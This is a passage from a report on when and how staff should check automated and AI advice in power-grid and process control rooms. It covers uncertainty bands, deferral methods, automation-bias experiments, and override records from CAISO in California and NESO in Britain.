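Power researchers have begun to use conformal prediction. *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies it to forecasts of renewable generation, without needing access to the forecasting model's inner workings. *A Conformal Prediction-Based Chance-Constrained Programming Approach for 24/7 Carbon-Free Data Center Operation* (2025) uses the split version to schedule power for data centres, and notes the need for bands that vary in width. If the band widens on days that are harder to forecast, staff can use its width to decide when to check. A band that always extends 2,500 MW either side of the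 forecast doesn't show which days are harder, though staff could still check whenever its upper edge exceeded the available generation.

### Inputs outside the training range

The simplest test for out-of-range inputs compares each input with its lowest and highest values in the training data. It catches a record low temperature but misses unusual combinations of ordinary values, such as a cold public holiday morning with heavy snow on the solar panels.

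*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) describes a more elaborate test, used in an AI controller for a local electricity network. The software estimates the range of outcomes of an action several times, using either separately trained copies of a neural network or a single one with parts randomly switched off. If the estimates all give the same wide range, the situation is familiar but risky, as on a day of broken cloud. If they give different ranges, the neural network has probably had little training on such conditions. When the disagreement about a chosen action passes a threshold, a conventional optimiser takes over and calculates a cautious action from the physics of the grid. Zhang tested the design in simulation.

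Zhang's fallback is a program, but a utility could use the same signal to call an operator. The distinction between risk and inexperience would help it decide when. A reviewer can't do much about passing clouds, so d is low for errors that come from chance. When errors come from the network's inexperience, a person who remembers the last big freeze, or who can phone a plant, may have information the model lacks.

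Some problems would be hard for any test of this kind to detect. Zhang points out that the slow ageing of cables and transformers can look like random noise, and that attackers can falsify measurements by amounts too small for conventional detectors to catch.

### Disagreement and shared errors

If two forecasts of Tuesday's peak differ by 4,000 MW, at least one of them must be wrong by 2,000 MW or more. Staff can know this days ahead without knowing which forecast is wrong. Disagreement is therefore a fairly reliable trigger for a manual check, and it takes little effort to detect. If both models use the same weather forecast, their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right.

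Adding human reviewers also helps less when they tend to miss the same errors. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) models an operator and an automatic monitor as two noisy, partly correlated channels, so their errors tend to coincide. Suppose half of all wrong demand forecasts come from a bad weather forecast that every reviewer accepts, and each reviewer independently catches 60% of the rest. One reviewer misses 70% of the errors, two miss 58%, and adding more can't bring the figure below 50%. If each reviewer independently caught 60% of all the errors, two would miss only 16%.

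In the basic rule, shared data reduces d but doesn't change c or f. The reviewer catches fewer errors, takes just as long, and may still reject a good forecast. The utility would do better to have the reviewer question the temperature forecast and leave the arithmetic to software.

### Physical limits and simulation

Software can check advice against physical limits before a person sees it. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) lists voltage limits, the heat ratings of equipment and the capabilities of power plants among the constraints that AI advice on power systems must respect. Mussi and colleagues add that grid operators apply limits to both the current network and the network as it would be after an outage, usually of a single element. Advice to reroute power could keep every line within its rating now but still fail the outage check because losing one line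 would overload another.

When advice breaches a limit, there is usually reason to reject it automatically and ask a person to find out why the software produced it. But advice can stay within every limit and still be wrong, as PJM's January forecast was.

Simulation goes further by testing what would happen if the operator followed the advice. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* describes Grid-Agent, a system that tries a remedy in an isolated environment, validates the result and can undo the changes before accepting the remedy.

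NREL, a US government laboratory now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies, has developed eGridGPT, a related tool for control rooms. It combines a language model with a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) introduce the tool in *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* and call for rigorous testing, validation and human oversight of such systems. Kroposki's NREL slides, *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, list studying 1,000 outage scenarios in 30 minutes among its uses, far more than an operator could study by hand.

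The slides do not show that every recommendation is simulated before the operator sees it. In an example of an alarm tool, the operator asks for simulations and then gets a series of yes-or-no prompts, including one about recalculating the power flows and another about changing the output of generators. Kroposki presents a fully automated combination of eGridGPT and the digital twin as a next step. Until simulation routinely comes first, an operator who answers "yes" may be approving an untested action.

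Even a good simulator shares some errors with the advice it is used to test. If both use the same demand forecast and that forecast is wrong, a remedy for the wrong level of demand will pass the test. In the contest, programs could simulate an action on the current grid, but the next line failure and future changes in demand were unknown.

### Rare faults and false alarms

Suppose a fault affects one in 10,000 sensor readings, and a detector catches 99% of the faults but raises a false alarm on 1% of the healthy readings. Out of a million readings, 100 are faulty and 999,900 are healthy. The detector raises 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about one alarm in 100 is real. That share is much lower than in the generator example, even though the detector is better, because the fault is much rarer.

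An alarm can be worth acting on even if it is wrong 99 times in 100. If advice based on a faulty reading is always wrong, an alarm raises p from 0.0001 to about 0.0098. With the invented costs from the basic rule, checking a flagged reading costs about $5,450 and avoids an expected loss of about $29,400.

A hundred sensors that each send a reading every minute would produce about 1,450 alarms a day, or one a minute. No control room could check them all properly. People also respond less to alerts as false alarms become more common, which *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) calls the "cry-wolf" phenomenon. As attention falls, d also falls, and checks that would have been worth making no longer are.

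One remedy is to require a second detector to confirm each alarm. If it has the same error rates and fails independently, the million readings produce about 98 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so roughly half are real. If both detectors respond to the same electrical interference, the improvement could be much smaller. Another remedy is to adjust the detector to suit the people who use it. Designers usually choose the setting at which the detector performs best alone, but Sorkin and Woods found that that setting does not give the best results for detector and operator together. The best setting depends partly on the operator's workload.

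### Learning to defer

Engineers can train a system to decide which cases to handle itself and which to pass to a person, an approach called learning to defer, instead of setting each trigger by hand. In principle, the system estimates how likely it is to be right on a given case and how likely the person is, and passes on the cases where the person's advantage justifies a manual check. It therefore needs records of how well people do on similar cases. A utility may have thousands of these for mild days but almost none for a record freeze, when deferring to a person could matter most.

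Most existing methods also assume that the person always performs equally well. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and Nguyen (2026) instead track how much work the person has already done and use curves from psychology to predict how accuracy changes with workload. They report that their method outperformed existing ones on several datasets. In a control room, the method could send fewer doubtful cases to an operator near the end of a night shift, when d is probably lower than at the start.

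*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) models the choice over time between an AI system that is cheap to run and a more reliable human-assisted arrangement. The model penalizes each handover, which discourages repeated switching, and allows for errors that come in clusters. In exploratory tests on two datasets, predictions that used past incidents did better than those that ignored them. A utility could apply this idea by lowering its threshold for a check for a few days after any bad forecast.

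Grid researchers have built systems that defer in a similar way, although not always to people. The programs in Marot and colleagues' contest alerted a simulated operator, and Zhang's network controller hands over to an optimiser.

### When there is no time to check

Once the deadline for a decision has passed, d is effectively zero, because a reviewer who finds the error can no longer prevent the loss. In the contest's simulator, an overloaded line might disconnect after 15 minutes. If a remedy took five minutes to work, the operator would have ten minutes to choose one. Marot and colleagues treated ten minutes as too short for an operator to study the problem, and considered 35 minutes ideal. In all three weeks where the best program failed without a valid alarm, it raised an alarm only ten minutes before the blackout, too late for a person to use the warning.

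Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, analysed an extreme case of this problem, in which an alert reports an engine failure during take-off. The pilot has one or two seconds to decide whether to stop or continue, and the right choice depends on whether the aircraft has reached a critical speed. Inagaki compared the expected losses and concluded that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide. The pilot should have authority when the aircraft is well below the critical speed. Close to it, the computer should take over if the pilot might hesitate. In experiments, decisions made with a clearer display, which showed "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure", were still less accurate than those made by shifting authority in this way.

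A system can give the operator a limited time to veto an action before it proceeds, an arrangement that falls between requiring approval and full automation. In a simulated nuclear plant emergency that Inagaki also describes, this arrangement gave the shortest expected completion time, while acting first and informing the operator afterwards produced the least mental workload. A time-limited veto makes sense when inaction is more dangerous than a wrong action. It is a poor safeguard for irreversible actions, because the action proceeds even if the operator is too busy to respond.

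If harm develops faster than a person can judge, the check has to come earlier. Engineers can decide months ahead which actions the software may take, and within what limits. This leaves time for simulations and outside review, and a single review covers every action within the limits. Utilities already work this way with protective relays, which disconnect a line when the current is too high. Engineers set the threshold in advance, and the relay then disconnects the line without anyone's approval.

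The software also needs an automatic fallback that works in conditions outside the approved limits. An optimiser that relies on a map of the network may give bad instructions after a storm has brought down lines that the map still includes. Manual control is no better as a fallback if the operator has only seconds to take over. Rapid switching can also cause problems. In experiments that Inagaki cites, a tracking task alternated between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and very short cycles disrupted people's performance. A utility could reduce this problem by requiring conditions to stay normal for some time before the software takes control again.

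## Experiments on whether people catch wrong advice

The reviewer in the previous section's invented example caught 60% of wrong forecasts and rejected 5% of good ones. Experiments can measure such rates well because the researcher knows which advice was wrong. But the experiments closest to utility work mostly gave people good advice and measured how much it helped, so they provide little evidence on how often a grid or plant operator would catch bad advice.

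### Trusting advice too much or too little

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by shutting down a healthy generator because software predicted a failure. In an error of omission, a person misses a real problem because the software didn't flag it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people in aviation and monitoring tasks have made both errors with older, non-AI automation. The report also cites evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis.

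Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explains both automation bias and complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little, in terms of attention. Researchers had usually studied the two separately. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency when operators had several tasks at once and manual work competed with the automated task for their attention. Control room operators face these conditions in a storm, when phone calls and alarms take up the time they would need to question a forecast. Both experts and beginners were susceptible, and simple practice or training did not eliminate the problem.

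*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, links automation bias to wrong advice and complacency to missing advice, while the international report uses "automation bias" for both.

People can also trust advice too little and reject correct advice. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, call over-reliance "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". Disuse of advice from software is also known as algorithm aversion.

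*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) examines how a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point and a sample of the general public responded to advice from an AI decision aid. In both samples, people rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice (automation bias). The rate of automation bias was 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other.

Automation bias could still be at least as dangerous for a utility as mistaken rejection of good advice. The result may partly reflect how often the aid was right, because people who see mostly good advice have more chances to reject good advice than to follow bad advice. The experiment also covered only errors of commission, and one wrong forecast that staff accept during a freeze could do more harm than many needless rejections in mild weather. Still, the result is a reason to measure mistaken rejections as well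 as missed errors, especially since mistaken rejections made up most of the cost of checking on ordinary days in the invented example.

### What operators did with AI assistants

TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, has an AI tool in its control room called GridOptions that suggests ways to prevent overloads over the next 24 hours. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues tested it with all of its users (*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, 2025). At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues tested ACAT, an early prototype that recommends remedies when losing one line or transformer would endanger the rest of the grid (*Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance*, 2022).

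*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of a recommendation system in a simulated formaldehyde plant. It also describes an earlier experiment on software that helps nuclear operators identify the right procedure for an abnormal event.

| Test | Participants | Wrong advice | Accuracy and speed | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
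| GridOptions | 8 senior operators | None | Nobody failed any of 11 steps; 4 needed no help | 0 out of 100, from 3 operators |
| ACAT | 1 power engineer | Rate not measured | No significant difference with or without the tool | Slightly higher with the tool |
| Formaldehyde plant | 47 or 48 people, mostly students | No planned errors | Faster with advice in 2 of 3 scenarios | Less frustration with advice |
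| Nuclear procedures | 32 graduate students | Rate not given | 25% fewer errors, 25% less time, 18% higher accuracy | Lower with advice |

The TenneT result shows that experienced operators can use the tool, but not that they can catch its mistakes, because the tool never offered a poor solution during the test, as Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers also didn't compare these operators with others working without the tool. The workload score came from three people, two of whom the researchers had chosen because they did especially well in the first session. The operators weren't handling a storm during the test, so they probably had more attention to spare than they would in an emergency.

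Operators sometimes skipped the last two steps, in which they would have opened a drawing of the substation to see exactly which switches to operate. They already knew the actions, so skipping the drawing saved time. But if the tool recommended an unusual action at a familiar substation, an operator would have had the best chance of noticing it by looking at the drawing.

In the ACAT test, the tool's recommendations had little influence on the participant, a power-systems research engineer with control-room experience. Over three part-days, he solved simulated emergencies with and without the tool. He often disregarded its recommendations and relied on the operations manual and his own knowledge. ACAT identified parts of the grid by number, whereas operators know substations by name, and some of its advice departed from normal practice.

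Ignoring the advice still took effort. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) estimated mental effort from how much the time between heartbeats varied. This variation tends to shrink as people concentrate harder. Of the six scenarios they could analyse, three, including the hardest, clearly took more effort with ACAT. One took less, and the evidence on the other two was mixed. They excluded a seventh because the engineer solved it from memory too quickly to yield enough data.

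It's unclear whether the engineer was wrong to reject the advice. The researchers were studying his behaviour and did not score each recommendation, and they concede that ACAT favoured actions that did not match operating procedures. Some of his rejections may have caught bad advice, as a manual check is meant to do. An experiment can distinguish disuse from good judgement only if it records which advice was right.

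The formaldehyde tests suggest that good advice can make people faster but less aware of what is happening. In one comparison, 25 volunteers had the AI system and 23 did not, and most were master's students in chemical engineering. In the first scenario, a control valve failed and the nitrogen flow dropped. The system's advice was to switch to manual control and set the flow to 5.6 cubic metres an hour. Volunteers with the system generally responded sooner, but they did worse than the others when researchers interrupted to ask about the current state of the plant and what would happen next.

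Abbas and colleagues, by contrast, report that the system increased awareness. The two analyses probably share participants, so the conflict may come from how awareness was measured. In the comparison of 48 volunteers, a questionnaire after each scenario showed no significant difference in awareness, and only the live questions showed a drop. People who have just fixed a fault by following instructions may feel that they understand the plant better than they do.

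If the drop is real, it could make wrong advice harder to catch, because an operator who has lost track of the plant has less to check an instruction against. The experiment did not test this directly. In the third scenario, the software's first recommendation did not solve the problem, but the software detected this itself and instructed the operator to call a supervisor.

The nuclear experiment produced the largest gains, but its participants were again students, with backgrounds similar to those of new operators. Novices may have more to gain than experienced staff, who already know which procedure fits which set of alarms. The experiment also measured how people performed with the system as it was, so the gains may not hold when the system picks the wrong procedure.

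More evidence on grid operators may come from CAB, an assistant that the French grid operator RTE has worked on with a railway, an aircraft maker and a telecoms company. *Combining User Centered Design and System Engineering* (Amokrane-Ferka, Rousseaux and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops in which operators helped design it. CAB makes recommendations only when the operator asks, and the operator can apply one or propose another solution. The researchers had not yet evaluated the final prototype with users when they wrote the paper.

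RTE and TenneT also take part in AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's progress report for the year to September 2025, lists 12 test scenarios and 62 performance measures. The project has protocols for measuring workload and trust, and software that simulates failures and cyberattacks, but the report contains no results from operators. Adding some deliberately wrong recommendations to those scenarios would be a fairly easy way to start measuring how often operators catch them.

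### People and AI together, compared with either alone

The broadest evidence on combining people with AI comes from outside control rooms. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

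Comparing an operator who uses the software with whichever of the two does better alone is a demanding test. Suppose an operator working alone picks the right remedy 80% of the time, the software alone picks it 90% of the time, and the operator using the software picks it 86% of the time. The combination is six percentage points better than the operator alone but four points worse than the software alone. A utility that could let the software act alone should care about the four-point loss. If the law or ordinary caution rules that out, the relevant comparison is with an operator who has no advice.

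Average accuracy can also understate the value of human review. A reviewer who made small mistakes on 50 mild days and prevented one blackout would look harmful if every day counted equally.

MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) reports that combinations of people and AI often fell short in decision-making tasks but showed promise in creative ones. That is discouraging for control rooms, where operators decide whether to accept the AI's advice. MIT Sloan also reports that combinations were more likely to succeed on tasks where people outperformed the AI working alone.

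This last finding supports learning to defer, but only where staff are better than the model at the cases they receive. A record freeze may be almost as unfamiliar to them as to the model. The experiments also predate current AI. As software improves, people will probably outperform it on fewer ordinary tasks, so it will be more important for a utility to find out where its staff still do better.

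### Which remedies have measured effects

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested software that withholds its advice from clinicians when it is unsure. This reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, in which a clinician misses a condition that is present. Some clinicians may have taken the lack of advice to mean that nothing was wrong. A maintenance crew could make the same mistake if its screen marks in red the generators likely to fail and leaves the rest unmarked. A missing mark could mean that a generator is healthy or that the software was too unsure to give a prediction, so the display would need to distinguish the two.

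Showing a confidence figure with every piece of advice means operators don't have to guess what a missing figure means, but they still have to decide how much weight to give each one. The international report lists accurate expectations of a system's performance as a possible mitigation, though this is a recommendation, not an effect measured in control rooms. A utility could follow it by telling staff how the model has performed in weather like today's, instead of quoting a monthly average.

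Explanations, a popular remedy for automation bias, don't reliably remove it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found evidence of automation bias and four that did not. Those counts can't show whether explanations reduced or increased the bias, because that requires comparing people who saw an explanation with similar people who did not.

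An explanation can be sound and still support a wrong answer. An operator who read PJM's reasoning for its January forecast could have become more confident in a figure based on the wrong temperature. An explanation is more useful for catching errors if it identifies the most important input and its source.

Slides published by NASA make a stronger case for transparency. They argue that a higher degree of automation brings larger benefits when it works and larger problems when it fails, partly because people lose track of the situation. Transparency could then reduce the harm from failures without giving up the benefits. GridOptions applies a related idea by giving the operator several possible remedies to choose between, with evidence for and against each. Its designers expect this to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, but the TenneT test could not confirm this because it included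 no poor advice. The ACAT researchers warn that transparency may not be enough to build trust if the advice doesn't improve.

Another proposal is for people to form their own judgement before they see the advice. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) used this order in an experiment on reading 20 tissue slides. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells on each slide, first alone and then with an AI estimate. The researchers counted automation bias when someone's first answer was right, the AI's was wrong, and the person changed to a wrong answer. They also measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

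weight of advice = |final − first| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

Suppose a forecaster first expects a peak of 143,000 MW, then sees a model's forecast of 147,000 MW and settles on 146,000 MW. The forecaster has moved 3,000 of the 4,000 MW towards the model's forecast, so the weight is 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. A high weight isn't bias in itself, because moving towards good advice is sensible.

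The pathology experiment used this order to detect automation bias. To test whether the order also prevents that bias, researchers would need a second group who saw the AI's estimate from the start. A more certain benefit for a utility is a record of what staff thought before the model could influence them. The utility could use these records to estimate how often staff catch wrong advice and how often they reject good advice. A forecaster with a whole morning can make an independent estimate, but an operator with ten minutes to relieve a line may not have time.

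Planted errors are wrong pieces of advice that a supervisor adds to test whether staff notice. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. None of the operator experiments described above tried this. Planted errors could keep people alert when real errors are rare, and would show managers which errors people miss. They might also make staff more suspicious of good advice, so a fair test would have to count mistaken rejections too. Planted errors are safest in a simulator, because a planted recommendation in a live control room could affect real equipment.

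Staff need practice in manual operation mainly so that they can work out a remedy themselves, both to run the system when the AI fails and to have an alternative in mind when they judge its advice. Relying on such practice to make them sceptical is risky, because Parasuraman and Manzey found that simple practice does not eliminate automation bias. Mussi and colleagues argue that systems which take over mental work must also preserve human skills.

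The operator experiments were too short to measure how quickly those skills fade. In a small example of the effect of recent practice, the ACAT engineer became faster as he got to know the simulated grid, and he attributed his short completion times to that familiarity. An operator who has spent a year approving remedies written by software would have less of it. A utility could measure the difference by having staff solve a standard set of faults without AI every few months and recording their times and errors.

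### From the laboratory to a long shift

Laboratory participants usually see far more wrong advice than control room operators would tolerate. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on medical emergencies with 35 clinicians, the simulated AI was right 75% of the time, a level also used in earlier studies. The researchers told participants that the AI could occasionally make mistakes but not how often, though at that rate participants would soon learn to expect errors.

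Experiments use such high error rates to keep the number of reviews manageable. Estimating a catch rate of about 60% to within ten percentage points takes roughly 92 pieces of wrong advice. To include that many, researchers need about 370 reviews if a quarter of the advice is wrong, but about 92,000 if one piece in 1,000 is wrong. Eight operators who each reviewed 20 pieces of advice a shift, 200 shifts a year, would take nearly three years to complete 92,000 reviews, and each would see a wrong piece about once every 50 shifts.

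Some differences between the laboratory and the control room should make trained staff better at catching errors. Five of the studies with automation bias in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies* recruited people through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. These participants had no stake in the answer and an incentive to finish quickly, whereas a grid operator who will have to explain a blackout has a strong reason to look carefully. In the same survey, three studies that gave experts a task from their own work found much weaker evidence of automation bias, and all four studies that found none also tested experts on suitable tasks. Experts are still susceptible, as Parasuraman and Manzey found, and a weaker bias can still cause an accident.

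Other differences should make staff worse at catching wrong advice. After months of correct advice, an operator has little reason to expect the next piece to be wrong. Quiet shifts may also reduce how much attention operators can give. Young and Stanton propose in *Attention and automation* that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when their work demands little of it. An operator might then respond slowly when an emergency begins and be overloaded once it is under way. This theory is compatible with the finding that complacency appears when people have too many tasks, but it implies that cutting workload will not always help.

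It isn't possible to say which effects are stronger in a real control room. According to the international report, the size of automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. A single factor for converting laboratory rates to control-room rates would therefore be unreliable.

Wickens and colleagues came closer to the operator's problem by giving people repeated experience of automation that worked, then studying how they responded to its first failure, which was either wrong or missing advice. A utility could do the same in a simulator, with weeks of ordinary sessions before the error. But each operator provides only one observation, because anyone who has discovered one error will be looking for the next. If all eight of TenneT's senior operators caught the error, the true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 31%, since eight people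 who each had a 69% chance of catching it would all do so about one time in 20. To lower that limit to 5%, about 60 operators would all have to catch the error, so several utilities would probably need to pool their results.

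## Operating records: how often staff override automated advice, and with what result

Control rooms keep records of many thousands of real decisions, far more than any experiment could collect. Grid operators in California and Britain publish figures on how often staff change or depart from what their software would do. Flint, Michigan, has a record of what crews found when they dug at sites recommended by a model. The staff in these records were doing their normal jobs, and their mistakes cost money. But nobody deliberately put errors in the software's advice, so it's often unclear whether the software or the person was right.

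Only the Flint model is clearly machine learning. The Californian and British systems mainly use conventional optimisation, in which engineers write the rules and software searches for the cheapest plan that satisfies them. Their records are still useful because staff face the same choice of whether to follow the advice or override it, usually within a few minutes.

### California: changing the forecast

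CAISO runs the high-voltage grid and the wholesale electricity markets for most of California. Its market software takes a demand forecast and finds the cheapest combination of plants, batteries and imports that will meet it. It does this an hour ahead, then every 15 minutes, then every five. FERC's *Order on Tariff Revisions* (2019), a decision by the federal energy regulator, describes the forecast as automated but doesn't name the method.

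Staff can raise or lower that forecast before each run, a practice CAISO calls imbalance conformance. They may do this if the forecast is wrong, a power plant has failed or clouds have cut solar output. They could instead wait for the software's plan and then give individual plants different orders. NV Energy, a utility in the same market, warned that such orders could conflict with the software, which would still be moving other generators to meet the wrong forecast. FERC agreed that changing the forecast first is often better.

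These adjustments are very common. From April to June 2018, CAISO had one in place for 53% of 15-minute periods and 73% of five-minute periods, and they averaged 1–2% of demand. One adjustment can last for many periods, so these percentages measure how much of the time an adjustment was in place, not how many adjustments staff made. Among the neighbouring areas that shared the market, the share of 15-minute periods with an adjustment ranged from zero to 88%. All of them used the same market software, though some supplied their own forecasts, so much of that range probably came from local conditions and habits.

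The latest full-year figures are in CAISO's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026), written by its independent market monitor. In 2025, staff added an average of about 1,400 MW to the forecast in the 15-minute market between 6 and 7 p.m., roughly 3% of the year's highest demand. That was about 400 MW less than the largest evening averages of 2023 and 2024. The largest hourly average for morning adjustments rose from about 70 MW in 2024 to 770 MW in 2025.

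Some adjustments were clearly responses to unusual conditions. In mid-March 2025, staff added 2,500 MW or more at times between 9 a.m. and 3 p.m., when solar output was unusually low. Most of the extreme evening adjustments came during a record heat wave in late May.

The everyday evening adjustment is harder to explain as a correction. If the forecast were too low by 1,400 MW every evening, someone could fix the forecast. And in the five-minute market, which runs closest to the moment of use, the average adjustment for the same hour was only 430 MW, so staff apparently never expected most of the extra demand to appear. According to CAISO's *WEIM Transfers, Hourly Interties and Load Conformance* (2022), the earlier adjustments are mainly meant to get plants into position and secure more imports. As the sun sets, solar output falls while demand stays high, so staff tell the software that demand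 will be higher than forecast to get spare capacity that can increase its output quickly.

### What California's adjustments cost and what they hide

The software buys spare capacity through the flexible ramping product. The monitor thinks this product covers too short a period to be much use, and wants a new one that would cover the next one to four hours. The monitor sees no other viable way to reduce the very large adjustments.

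The software has also contained mistakes that staff may have been compensating for. Hildebrandt (2018), in *Department of Market Monitoring Comments on Imbalance Conformance Enhancements Proposal*, reported that adjustments in the hour-ahead and 15-minute markets nearly doubled in 2017. Calculation errors had made the software buy too little ramping capacity in up to about half of all 15-minute periods, an average of 564 MW instead of the required 949 MW. CAISO corrected many of the errors in March 2018, but large evening adjustments continued, so the errors can't fully explain the adjustments.

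If staff were compensating for that mistake, their overrides were right, but they may also have made the mistake harder to notice. Powerex, an electricity trader, similarly argued to FERC that frequent and predictable adjustments could mask faults in the market's design. A utility whose override rate suddenly doubles should therefore check the software for faults before it retrains the staff.

The monitor's main cost complaint is that the adjustments raise evening prices in the 15-minute market. Hildebrandt also linked the 2017 increase to more imports and more plants being started. FERC, however, expected adjustments to reduce the number of direct orders to plants, which can require extra payments. Energy from those orders met only 0.41% of CAISO's demand in 2025, and their excess cost was about $8.4 million, compared with a total wholesale cost of $8.45 billion. The orders would probably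 have cost more if staff had not adjusted the forecast, but it's unclear how much more.

The monitor accepts that operators need spare capacity and concludes that the market should buy it openly. That conclusion doesn't settle whether 1,400 MW is the right amount. In August 2026, a commenter was still asking for more analysis of what drives the real-time adjustments and how they affect the market, according to slides from CAISO (2026).

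Human adjustments can also be crude. In an example from FERC's order, an operator has 30 minutes to correct a 500 MW imbalance and enters all 500 MW at once, because working out a series of five-minute steps would take too long. If the software then can't buy all 500 MW for the next five minutes, it registers a shortage and the price can jump to $1,000 per megawatt-hour, even though the grid didn't need all that power yet.

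CAISO therefore uses a "limiter" that stops the price jumping when the operator's adjustment seems to have caused the shortage. Under the rule in force in 2017, the limiter acted in 91% of shortages in the five-minute market. Hildebrandt calculated that a revised rule, based mainly on how much the adjustment has just changed, would have acted in about 20%. Both calculations used the same shortages and adjustments, so the difference came only from the test for attributing a shortage to the operator.

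### When the software took over the job

CAISO's day-ahead process allows a better before-and-after comparison. After the day-ahead market closes, software checks whether enough capacity will be available to meet the next day's forecast demand. Staff can raise the requirement in case demand is higher than forecast or wind and solar output is lower (CAISO, 2024).

Staff once set this margin by adding separate allowances for demand, renewable output, changes in solar power within the hour and other risks such as fires. CAISO (2023) found that the resulting requirements were too high. One would expect this from adding cautious estimates together, since the bad outcomes rarely all happen on the same day.

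By 2025, staff were choosing among statistical margins estimated by a model fitted to past data. They used no margin on 52% of days, a margin meant to cover half of likely outcomes on 33%, and the most cautious margin, meant to cover 97.5%, on only 4%. Staff had some reason to doubt the model. In a related test of whether each area has enough supply, its margins were meant to cover 95% of outcomes but covered 88–92%, depending on the area.

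On 1 May 2026, CAISO began buying a reserve through the day-ahead market to cover much of the same uncertainty. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Department of Market Monitoring report*, found that staff made no day-ahead adjustments in May and made them on only two days in June. In July they added an average of 125 MW, down from 835 MW a year earlier.

Three months is a short trial, and differences in the weather could account for some of the drop. Still, the timing suggests that many of the old adjustments met a need that the software had not been designed to meet. The capacity still cost money after the change. Payments for the new reserve totaled about $10.6 million over the three months, including payments in two areas outside California.

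### Britain: passing over the cheapest unit

NESO keeps supply and demand equal on Great Britain's grid. It does much of this through the Balancing Mechanism, in which owners of power plants and batteries name their prices for changing how much they generate or consume. Software ranks the available units by price, and control-room engineers decide which instructions to send. The dispatch software is best understood as conventional optimisation, since it looks for a low-cost set of instructions that respects the grid's limits. According to Modo Energy, a company that sells data on batteries, NESO is meant to use the cheapest units first. A unit is "skipped" when NESO uses a more expensive one instead.

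The skip rate is roughly the energy skipped divided by the energy that was cheap enough to use. NESO's *Skip Rate* (2026) defines its main version as "a measure of avoidable skips", so it leaves out units that engineers could not have used. For example, many units need long notice before they can connect to the grid, and engineers generally work no more than four hours ahead.

Engineers can have good reasons to skip a battery. A cheap battery can't help if the power line between it and the shortage is already full. A battery may also run out of charge before the need ends, and engineers have not always been able to see how much energy it has left. NESO describes a change to Britain's grid rules, GC0166, that requires battery owners to provide better information about their batteries' remaining energy.

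Sending instructions also takes time, so an engineer who needs 500 MW quickly might instruct one large gas plant rather than ten 50 MW batteries. In January 2024, the operator relaunched software that instructs many batteries at once, after technical problems had forced it to withdraw the software the previous month. Energy-Storage.news' *Great Britain's battery fleet dispatching 47% more energy* reports that about half of the battery volume then went through the new platform.

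Battery owners lose income when NESO skips them. In 2023 their trade body complained that NESO had skipped large batteries 80% of the time on average between November 2022 and May 2023, according to Energy-Storage.news' *UK* (2023). In a separate letter, developers claimed that NESO passed over some sites 90% of the time when power lines were full. They argued that this raises bills, wastes renewable energy and burns more fossil fuel, according to Energy-Storage.news' *UK's Electricity System Operator 'underusing' battery storage to solve network constraints*. NESO responded to the owners in 2024 by promising an updated dispatch algorithm and an agreed definition of a skip, among other steps, according to Energy-Storage.news' *UK ROUNDUP*.

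The skip rate depends heavily on which units are counted as available. Modo Energy (2025) worked through NESO's method for battery "bids", in which the owner offers to take power from the grid or supply less to it. The skip rate was 82% at one stage of the calculation and 38% at the next, after NESO removed more units that it considered unavailable. Engineers' decisions were the same in both cases, so an owner can quote the higher figure and NESO the lower one without either making an arithmetic error. NESO also reissued all its skip-rate data twice in 2025 to correct errors.

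Accounts of the latest trend conflict:

- NESO (2026) reported in the summer that the skip rate for batteries had stayed roughly constant during the year, while the rate for gas plants had fallen since January.
- ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026), published in July, credited a fall in skip rates to changes at NESO and in the grid rules. NESO warned that it had already made the easiest improvements.
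- Modo Energy's *Battery skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism are worsening in 2026* (2026) took the opposite view in September.
- Modo Energy's *ME BESS GB* (2026) reported that in August NESO accepted only 5% of the offers from batteries that were cheap enough to use.

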